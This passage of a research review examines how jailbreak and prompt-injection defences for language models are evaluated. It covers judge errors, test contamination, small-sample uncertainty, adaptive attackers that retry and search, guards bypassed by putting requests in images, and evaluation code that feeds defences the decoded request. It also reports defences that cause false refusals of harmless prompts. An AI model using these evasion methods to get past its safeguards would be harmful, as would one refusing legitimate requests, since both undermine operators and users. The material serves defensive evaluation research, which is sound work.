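Some agreement happens by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where A is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the HarmBench classifier on defended models, A was 0.90 and κ was 0.80, which implies that Aₑ was about 0.50.

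The gap between the two columns may come from how the answers were chosen, rather than from defended models being easier to judge. Luo and Han deliberately included 200 answers from experiments where the automated labels looked doubtful. The percentages fit a split of 350 undefended answers and 150 defended ones, which would put all 200 of those answers in the first column.

Xu and colleagues tested judges on 300 JailbreakBench answers labelled by three experts. A judge made of several cooperating model agents estimated an attack success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the experts' figure. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but used about one-eighteenth as many tokens. Comparing overall rates can hide a judge's errors, because calling ten safe answers harmful and ten harmful answers safe leaves the rate unchanged. However, the multi-agent judge also classified individual answers accurately,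 with an F1 score of 0.99.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's two kinds of error affect the result. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successful. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems are equally safe (α = 50%) and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A judge's overall accuracy therefore does not show whether a comparison is fair.

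Suppose a defence reduces true attack success from 60% to 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% throughout. The measured rates are 62% and 27%, so a real reduction of 83% looks like one of 56%. If the defence also changes the style of the answers, the judge's error rates may change too, and the measured improvement could be too small or too large. Similarly, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking a judge separately for each target model and each attack. A test of a defence should also check the judge with and without the defence.

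Rando and colleagues describe a more direct problem, which is that a defence can filter its answers with the same model as the judge, or one much like it. In the extreme case, it blocks every answer the judge would count as harmful and gets a perfect score, even though it lets through every harmful answer the judge misses. Kim and Cho's rewriting test partly had this problem, because one classifier did both jobs. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge, in which case the evaluation counts a harmful answer as a successful defence.

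### Testing harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and OR-Bench also collects borderline but harmless prompts. Both measure false refusals, but neither measures the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers, but judges tend to favour longer ones. The current version therefore uses a statistical model to estimate the result without the effect of length. Without this correction, defences that add warnings or explanations could score higher because of the extra words.

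The two kinds of test can give conflicting results. One of Luo and Han's combinations raised GPT-5.4 mini's AlpacaEval score by 1.4% but blocked 7.6% of the XSTest prompts, none of which were blocked without it. The blocked prompts included questions about fictional characters' credit card details. Luo and Han consider such cases extreme, and the AlpacaEval result suggests that most users would seldom encounter them, though a novelist or a security trainer might do so often.

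Besides attack success, the Security Cube measures how a defence affects ordinary tasks and how much time, memory and how many tokens it uses. For the ordinary tasks, Xu and colleagues used logic, mathematics and questions about American football. None of these sounds dangerous, so a defence could refuse many sensitive but legitimate questions without lowering its score.

### Keeping the test separate from the defence

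A test of a zero-shot defence has two extra requirements. Researchers must not use the test attacks to choose the defence's wording, threshold or other settings, and the models involved should not have been trained on the benchmark. Researchers can meet the first requirement by making all their choices with harmless prompts or a separate set of attacks, then leaving the defence unchanged for the final test.

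Some papers openly break the first rule. SmoothLLM and MINE, for example, chose settings using results on test attacks. The effect can be severe. The injection detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* fell from a perfect score to zero on new documents, though these may also have been harder.

The second requirement is harder to check. Rando and colleagues say that a truly separate test set "no longer really exists" for models trained on so much of the internet. To examine the problem, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench, then attacked them using both HarmBench's goals and a new set chosen to overlap with it as little as possible. Each row of the table averages their results over 13 attacks and two models.

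| Models | Attack success, HarmBench goals | Attack success, new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Training on HarmBench cut attack success by almost half on its own goals and by almost as much on new ones. This suggests that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests more generally, rather than only memorising the HarmBench goals. Testing a model on new goals may therefore fail to reveal that it has trained on the old ones.

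One figure in the table is doubtful. The published results for the trained Qwen model on the new goals are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench for all 13 attacks, apparently because of a copying error. Mistral's results on the new goals do not have this problem, and they show a smaller fall, from 55.2% to 37.1%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure to HarmBench does not fully explain why the two newer models are safer, since the older models still had higher attack success rates after being trained on it. This is reasonable, but the newer models differ in many other ways. The experiment also tested models without added defences, and a guard trained on HarmBench might benefit more or less than a target model.

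### What a small test can show

With the question placed last, each model in the LLM Self Defense test caught 49 of its own 50 harmful answers. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that should include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One common choice, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. For 49 out of 50, the interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. The guard might miss one harmful answer in ten or one in 250.

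A perfect result is also uncertain. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7.1%. With 100 attacks, one for each goal in JailbreakBench, it is 3.7%. If two strong defences both block every attack, the test therefore cannot show which is better.

Larger benchmarks reduce the uncertainty slowly. Souly and colleagues calculate that their 313 requests can measure a jailbreak's average score to within 0.046 in the worst case, with 90% confidence. Repeating each request also has a limited benefit. If a researcher tries 100 goals 15 times each, the 1,500 answers are not independent, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

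These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for judging errors, badly chosen goals or a missing type of attack, any of which could matter more.

### When attacks are rare

Many benchmarks contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but most real users are not attacking the system. Suppose a guard catches 98% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and sees one attack in every 1,000 requests. Out of 100,000 requests:

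| | Requests | Flagged by the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 98 |
| Harmless requests | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,097 |

Only 98 of the 1,097 alerts are correct, or about 9%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, 99% of the same guard's alerts would be correct. In general, if the guard catches a share r of attacks, flags a share f of harmless requests, and attacks make up a share b of all requests, the share of correct alerts is

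rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. 999 false alarms in 100,000 requests may do little harm if the system sends the flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. But if it refuses the user or suspends the account, it penalises roughly ten innocent people for every attacker it catches.

For half the alerts to be correct, the guard would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless requests. XSTest is too small to show this. Even if a guard flagged none of its 250 harmless prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be 1.5%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,800 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and the prompts would have to resemble those real users send.

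## What happens when the attacker can try again and adapt?

Most of the success rates given so far come from static evaluations, in which the tester uses a fixed set of attack prompts, written without regard to the defence, and usually sends each one once. A real attacker can read the refusal, change the prompt and try again. Tests with such adaptive attackers have exposed weaknesses in individual defences, including the JBShield detector. Larger experiments show how common these weaknesses are, and how much of the problem comes from having more attempts.

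### Why testers assume an attacker who knows the defence

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for this in 1883, in an essay on military ciphers. An army can quickly change a captured key but cannot easily replace its whole cipher system, so the system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Defences for language models are also hard to keep secret, because researchers publish them, often with the code, and many operators use the same ones.

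The attacker chooses an attack after the operator has installed the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests should reflect this. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. Encryption can legitimately rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, because breaking it would take more than any existing machine can do. In their view, a defence that falls after a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors offers no comparable protection.

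Research on image recognition had already shown the danger of weak tests. Leading conferences published many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Something similar happened with language models. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reported 100% success, as judged by GPT-4, on models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and all the Claude models of the time. The researchers adapted their prompts and methods to each model.

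### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 defences, only two of which were strictly zero-shot. The work later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Spotlighting, task repetition |
| Training-free, but not zero-shot | RPO (a program fits its prompt to known attacks), MELON (its prompt contains worked examples) |
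| Trained | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Protect AI Detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Data Sentinel |
| Proprietary | Google's Model Armor |

They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient search** uses the model's weights to choose tokens, as GCG does.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own results. The model proposes a prompt, sees the defended system's output and a score, and revises the prompt over five rounds.
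- **Evolutionary search** keeps the most promising prompts and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- **People** took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to beat each defence, so the results don't rank the defences. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learned to raise their score without achieving the goal.

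Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and gradient search 96%. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with evolutionary search. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by PIGuard, a trained injection detector, succeeded 71% of the time, a lower rate than for most defences. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 74% without it.

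The next table covers training-free defences against indirect prompt injection. The test used 80 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, leaving out its banking agents. Each cell gives the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attack, then that of the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% |
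| Task repetition | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static evaluation could not have shown whether a defence helped. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and task repetition do not make a model more robust. The results for Gemini and Llama support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 47% with spotlighting and 75% without it. The gap is large for 80 scenarios, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary from run to run. The researchers expect a bigger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

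MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its second, hidden run of the agent. On Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's design. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but repeated attempts alone were enough to beat MELON in most scenarios.

The contest entrants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on task repetition and 69 on MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because it combines the results of hundreds of entrants but includes only one run of the search. Among those who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best individual succeeded in 75%.

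*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later test on a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. Fixed injections had low success rates against MELON, PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases, because the fixed test covered 420 cases while the adaptive test covered 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

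Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of their attacks would certainly fail against such a system, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. These systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

### Ten attempts on two open models

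An attacker with far fewer resources can also gain a lot by persisting. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 harmful goals from HarmBench. The static test used one fixed prompt for each goal. In the adaptive test, a third small model, Mistral 7B, wrote its own prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt, with up to ten attempts per goal. It could not see the target's weights or system prompt, and was not told which defence was in place.

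The researchers compared a self-reminder, spotlighting and a layered defence of their own. All three are zero-shot. The layered defence works as follows:

1. The software puts the user's message between delimiters and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. A safety reminder comes last.
2. The model writes an answer, which the software holds back.
3. The same model reads the answer in a fresh prompt, without the user's message. If it finds the answer harmful, the software sends a refusal instead.

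An earlier version protected only requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful goals as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore removed the classifier and applied both layers to every request.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
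| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in every column, but on Qwen the attacker still achieved almost half of the goals. Compared with no defence, it cut the success rate on Qwen by 71% in the static test but by only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. On Llama, the reduction fell only from 82% to 75%. The output check depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own answers, so the same design can protect one model much better than another.

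On Llama, the static test did not distinguish the self-reminder from spotlighting, because their results differed by only one percentage point on 300 goals, which could easily be chance. When the attacker had ten attempts, spotlighting failed about twice as often as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues say the static test ranked the two defences in the wrong order, but it would be more accurate to say that it did not rank them. On Qwen, the two defences were still indistinguishable after ten attempts.

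They suggest, but did not test, that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data but has less to dispute in a plain statement of safety obligations. The self-reminder also made Llama refuse 22.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 13.6% for spotlighting, so it may work partly by making the model more reluctant to answer in general. It is unclear whether the layered defence improves on the reminder for Llama, since the gap between 11.7% and 16.3% has a p-value of 0.10.

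### What the output check adds and what the defence costs

Bayoumi and colleagues saved the answers that the output check blocked, so they could calculate how the input layer would have performed alone. On Qwen, static attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with only the delimiters and reminder, and 9.7% of the time with the check added. On Llama, the check lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

Combining two input defences achieved much less. Spotlighting alone had a rate of 20.3% on Qwen, and adding a reminder improved this by only two points. Both methods depend on the model following an added instruction while it reads the attacker's message, and they tend to fail on the same goals. When the adaptive attacker achieved a goal against spotlighting on Qwen, it also achieved that goal against the self-reminder 73% of the time. The output check can catch different failures because its prompt does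 not include the attacker's message. However, these estimates of the check's contribution come from the fixed prompts, and it may contribute more or less when an attacker adapts to it.

The layered defence raised false refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Refusals of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts rose by only 1.5 points on each model, which could be due to chance. The harmful prompts are plainly worded, and the undefended models already refused 88.5% and 96.5% of them, which left little room for improvement.

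Most of the false refusals came from the input layer. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Using the output check without the added instructions might keep much of the protection and cause fewer false refusals, but the researchers did not test this. The check takes fairly little compute, because the model reads one answer and replies with a single word.

### The arithmetic of retrying

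Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With the layered defence on Qwen, one fixed prompt worked on 9.7% of goals. If every goal had a 9.7% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed on

1 − 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 64%

of them. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 45%, which is what one would expect if some goals are much harder than others. For D goals, each with its own chance p_d, the expected success rate after k attempts is

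(1/D) Σ_d [1 − (1 − p_d)ᵏ].

For example, suppose that half the goals are impossible and each attempt at the others works 19.4% of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 9.7%, but ten attempts succeed on about 44% of goals, close to the observed 45%. Real goals surely don't fall into two such neat groups. The comparison is approximate because the 9.7% comes from benchmark prompts, while the attacker wrote its own. Across the eight combinations of model and defence, the success rates of the attacker's first attempts were within seven percentage points of the static rates.

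Differences in difficulty between goals could also explain why the results for the self-reminder and spotlighting diverged on Llama. Retrying helps an attacker a great deal when a defence occasionally fails on many goals, but little when it nearly always fails on the same few.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts are very resistant. For most of the models, this average followed a power law, −log(success rate) ≈ ak⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. On Llama 3 8B, the average rose faster because every prompt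 worked within the attempt budget, leaving no resistant group.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same slowing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injection attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally difficult, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The model therefore resisted some attacks far better than one would expect from the single-attempt rate, but a test that stopped at one attempt would have missed most of the failures.

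An attacker may not need to change the prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) took 100 answers to each unchanged harmful request and measured a 50% attack success rate with a model as the judge. The rate was 100% when answers without a refusal phrase were counted as successes, so more attempts also give a poor judge more chances to make a mistake.

### Whether attackers learn from the replies

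Retrying could help because the attacker learns from each refusal, or just because it gets another chance. To separate these two explanations, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the goals with Qwen's replies hidden, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. The table shows how many of the 100 goals the attacker achieved.

| Test on Qwen | No defence | Layered defence |
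|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the gain came from the extra attempts. Letting the attacker see the replies added two successful goals without a defence and seven with the layered defence, and both differences could be chance. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from seeing the replies, especially against the layered defence. When the researchers repeated the visible-reply attack with a new random seed, the totals were again 72 without a defence and 48 with the layered defence, although about a quarter of individual goals changed outcome.

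*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on stronger models, suggests the opposite. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacker controls part of the text that an assistant reads, such as a supplier's email or an author's reply to reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, but the defender started afresh each time, as it would if someone kept opening new chats with the same assistant.

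| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, a single-round test would have made all three models look almost invulnerable.

Luck alone does not easily explain these results. Attackers won 3 of the 945 contests in the first round and another 32 in the next two. If every attempt had the same chance of success, each later round should have added no more wins than the first. The first round's low count may reflect a cautious opening prompt, but a separate experiment also suggests that the attacker learns. It won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when it could not, although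 it still had 15 attempts.

Jain, Hartmann and Li hid the attacker's earlier prompts from it as well as the target's replies, so it could not deliberately try something new, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues hid only the replies. The targets in the two experiments also differed greatly. Any reasonable variation may succeed against a 7-billion-parameter model, while the attacker may need to find a particular weakness in a stronger one.

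Memory can help the defender too. In another experiment, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the assistant had no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% when it remembered them. An attacker who can open a new session can avoid this protection unless the operator links the sessions in some other way.

Jain, Hartmann and Li also tested a zero-shot defence, a paragraph instructing the assistant to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, it reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In the two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. Successes stayed at 18 of 45 in a scenario where the attacker tried to extract another user's password, which makes sense because that attack does not depend on a contradiction. The paragraph's example, a "high risk" finding later marked "cleared", closely resembles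 one of the test scenarios, so the result may not carry over fully to unfamiliar tasks.

### Why a collection of successful attacks is not enough

Testers could save time by reusing attacks from an earlier adaptive test, but those attacks may be a poor test of a new model. When Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed 62 successful sequences of prompts, the sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model but in only 11.8% on other models. Bayoumi and colleagues found that 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen also worked on Llama with the same defence.

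Different attackers also find different weaknesses. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* tests, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them alone, though they used three times as many contests. An attacking model may refuse to write some prompts that a person would try, so even several models can miss important attacks.

### Is a determined attacker the right test?

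Many attackers lack both the skill and the patience of Nasr and colleagues. Simple defences can stop jailbreaks copied from a website, as the self-reminder did, and even Nasr and colleagues say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Making attacks take more effort can also deter more capable attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over a similar period. The institute could still jailbreak every system it tested. These improvements came from companies investing heavily in safeguards, so they don't show that a short safety prompt would make attacks much harder.

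Beating simple defences seems to take much less effort. Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with either spotlighting or task repetition, and 20 with MELON. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians were 58 without a defence, 73.5 with spotlighting, 38 with task repetition and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude failed searches, which matter more on GPT-5 Mini. Even so, a program can easily make a few dozen extra queries.

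MELON made a clearer difference against the human attackers in the contest. In the scenario used to test it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On four of the six models used to test Spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. Entrants chose how often to submit and could reuse a prompt that worked, so these shares are only a rough measure of how much effort a successful attack took.

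Automated attacks also let an attacker keep trying with little effort. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on recent Claude models without any added defence. Fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The adaptive attack TAP worked on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, usually within one or two rounds of revision. A TAP attempt tries many prompts and a fixed disguise uses one, so the gap reflects the number of prompts as well as adaptation. Still, the attacker was an open-weight model running on local hardware, with no human expert involved.

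Some attackers get little feedback. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may never learn how the victim's assistant responded, so they cannot revise the instruction as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did. But they may be able to practise on their own account with the same product, and the replay results suggest that an attack developed there would often work again. A private assistant that a company builds with its own prompts and tools is harder to imitate.

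Evaluations can account for an attacker's effort without assuming unlimited resources. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less weight to a successful attack the more steps it took. However, an attack that rarely works and one that works slowly can get similar scores, so reporting success after one, ten and 100 attempts would be more informative. This would also help in evaluating multi-turn attacks, since *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that some depend much more than others on how many interactions the tester allows.

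Small teams can run such adaptive tests. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of theirs in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, or roughly four minutes per goal. Ten attempts by a small attacking model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do, but they revealed failures that the static test had missed.

How much resistance a system needs depends on what one successful attack would allow. An operator might accept occasional failures in a chatbot that can only produce text, but not in an agent that can delete files or transfer money. Willison, discussing an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts by June 2026, still advised against using such systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 0.06% per attempt.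 The 6,000 failures would be weak evidence about a more sophisticated attacker's chances, because that attacker's attempts would not be typical.

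## How much of the measured safety comes from the defence?

A defended system's refusals can come from the added guard or from the target model's own safety training. Published results usually combine the two, so a low attack success rate doesn't show how much the guard contributed. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Using the same guard, models, harmful requests and judge throughout, they found that the guard made 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals, depending on which text it received.

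### Counting the guard's refusals

The guard in the main test was WildGuard, a trained classifier. It isn't zero-shot, but the same count works for any guard that blocks requests. When WildGuard flags a request, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never sends the request to the model. The researchers counted the guard's blocks by searching the saved responses for that exact message, and a judge counted refusals among the other responses. If the guard made G refusals and the model made M, the guard's share is

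G / (G + M).

The target models were InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, both open models that accept text and images. In one test, 100 harmful requests disguised as code-completion tasks were sent to InternVL3. The guard blocked 28 and the model refused 34, so the guard's share of the blocks and refusals was 28/62, or 45%. Attacks still succeeded 48% of the time, because 35 other responses were harmful and 13 of the 34 refusals went on to give some harmful help.

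| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The encoded attack | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The requests in the image row were plainly worded, while those in the other two rows were encoded. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the plain requests when they were given as text.

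### Requests sent as images

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text. When the researchers put a harmful request in an image, the accompanying text said only to answer the question shown, and the software passed only that text to the guard. WildGuard's blocks fell from 100 to 0 and Llama Guard 3's from 81 to 0, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise the request's wording.

The guards never received these requests, so it would be misleading to say they misjudged them. The guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images. GuardReasoner-VL, a trained guard that accepts images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

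The combined results on InternVL3 hid most of this difference. The system refused all 100 harmful image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with WildGuard, but GuardReasoner-VL itself refused 99 of the requests and WildGuard refused none.

GuardReasoner-VL also blocked many harmless requests. When these were given as images, it blocked 11 of 100 ordinary requests and 81 of 100 that researchers had chosen because they resemble harmful ones. It blocked text requests at similar rates, so it was not particularly weak on images.

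A zero-shot guard built on a general-purpose model would have the same gap if the operator sent it only the text. Transcribing images before running a text guard might help, but the study did not test this.

### Giving the defence the hidden request

Software that tests encoded attacks has to store two versions of each request. The target model receives the encoded version, and the judge compares the model's answer with the plain version. A deployed defence would receive only the encoded version. If an evaluator gives the defence the plain version, the test removes the encoding that the defence was supposed to handle.

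This error made a large difference to ECSO, a zero-shot defence for models that accept images. ECSO has four steps:

1. The target model answers the user's message.
2. The model checks whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the software returns the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model describes the attached image in words.
4. The model answers the request again, using the description instead of the image and following an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

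The last three steps each include a copy of the user's request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues compared the results when this copy was the plain request with those when it was the encoded attack. ECSO does nothing without an image, so they attached an unrelated image to each prompt.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to reduce attack success from 68% to 5%, a benefit of 63 percentage points, when it received the plain request. When it received the encoded attack, the benefit was 3 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had collected these two sets of results on different days, so they repeated the comparison under matching conditions. The benefit with the encoded attack rose to 11 points but was still not statistically significant. The exact size of the error is uncertain, but most of ECSO's apparent benefit came from receiving the plain request instead of the encoded attack.

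The researchers had expected the plain request to help the model recognise harmful answers in step 2. They tested this on InternVL3 and Pixtral by giving the plain request to one step at a time. Giving it only to step 2 made no significant difference. Giving it only to step 4 reduced the success rate of the code-completion attack from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. The improvement came from the model being more likely to refuse in step 4, where it was now answering a plainly harmful request instead of an encoded one, and not from a more accurate check.

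How much the error matters depends on how a defence uses the text. The table shows attack success on InternVL3 with the code-completion attack.

| Defence | No defence | Defence receives plain request | Defence receives encoded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57% | 1% | 48% |
| ECSO, with an unrelated image | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| Semantic smoothing | 57% | 3% | 2% |

WildGuard bases its whole decision on the text it receives, so giving it the plain request instead of the encoded prompt can change that decision. The same substitution made little difference to semantic smoothing, because that defence always rewrites the encoded prompt and the researchers gave the plain request only to the part that votes on the answers. SAGE, which adds safety instructions around the user's message, avoids this error because the defence and the target model read the same text. Replacing that text with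 the plain request would remove the encoded attack altogether.

Stronger attacks might not reveal the problem. Even if an adaptive attacker searched for better encodings, the defence would still receive the plain request each time.

### How the error enters through code

An evaluator can copy a defence's published code faithfully and still run the defence on the wrong text. ECSO's reference implementation uses a single prompt field for every step, which works when the benchmark's request and the attacker's message are the same. When a researcher adds an encoded attack, one field cannot hold both versions, and the defence may receive the plain one. The test then finishes without a warning and with a lower attack success rate.

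Zhang, Guan and colleagues also examined four other sets of research code and a benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, which stores the two versions side by side without marking which one the attacker sends. One defence's code stored both but never used the plain version. Another defence read only the model's answer, so this error could not affect it. A detector kept the two versions in separate, documented fields, which is the solution the researchers recommend.

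They found no published result inflated by this error. The only confirmed case is the difference they measured in their own experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the problem is widespread.

Other faults in test software can make a defence look more or less effective than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a fault that discarded 39 of 43 prompt injections before they reached the agent. Those injections could not succeed, so a test could count them as stopped by the defence.

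Another fault made the system look less safe than it was. The scoring program counted an attack as successful if the agent used a particular tool, without checking what the agent did with it. An agent that sent an email the user wanted could therefore be counted as having sent the attacker's email. Checking the details of each action reduced the measured attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%.

### Share of refusals and actual benefit

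Even a correctly measured guard share doesn't show how much harm the guard prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway. Measuring the guard's benefit requires a matched run without the guard.

The next table shows how different a guard's share and its benefit can be. It covers WildGuard and the plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model and form of request | Guard's share of refusals | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
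|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, text | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral, text | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| InternVL3, image | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Pixtral, image | 0% | 60% | 59% |

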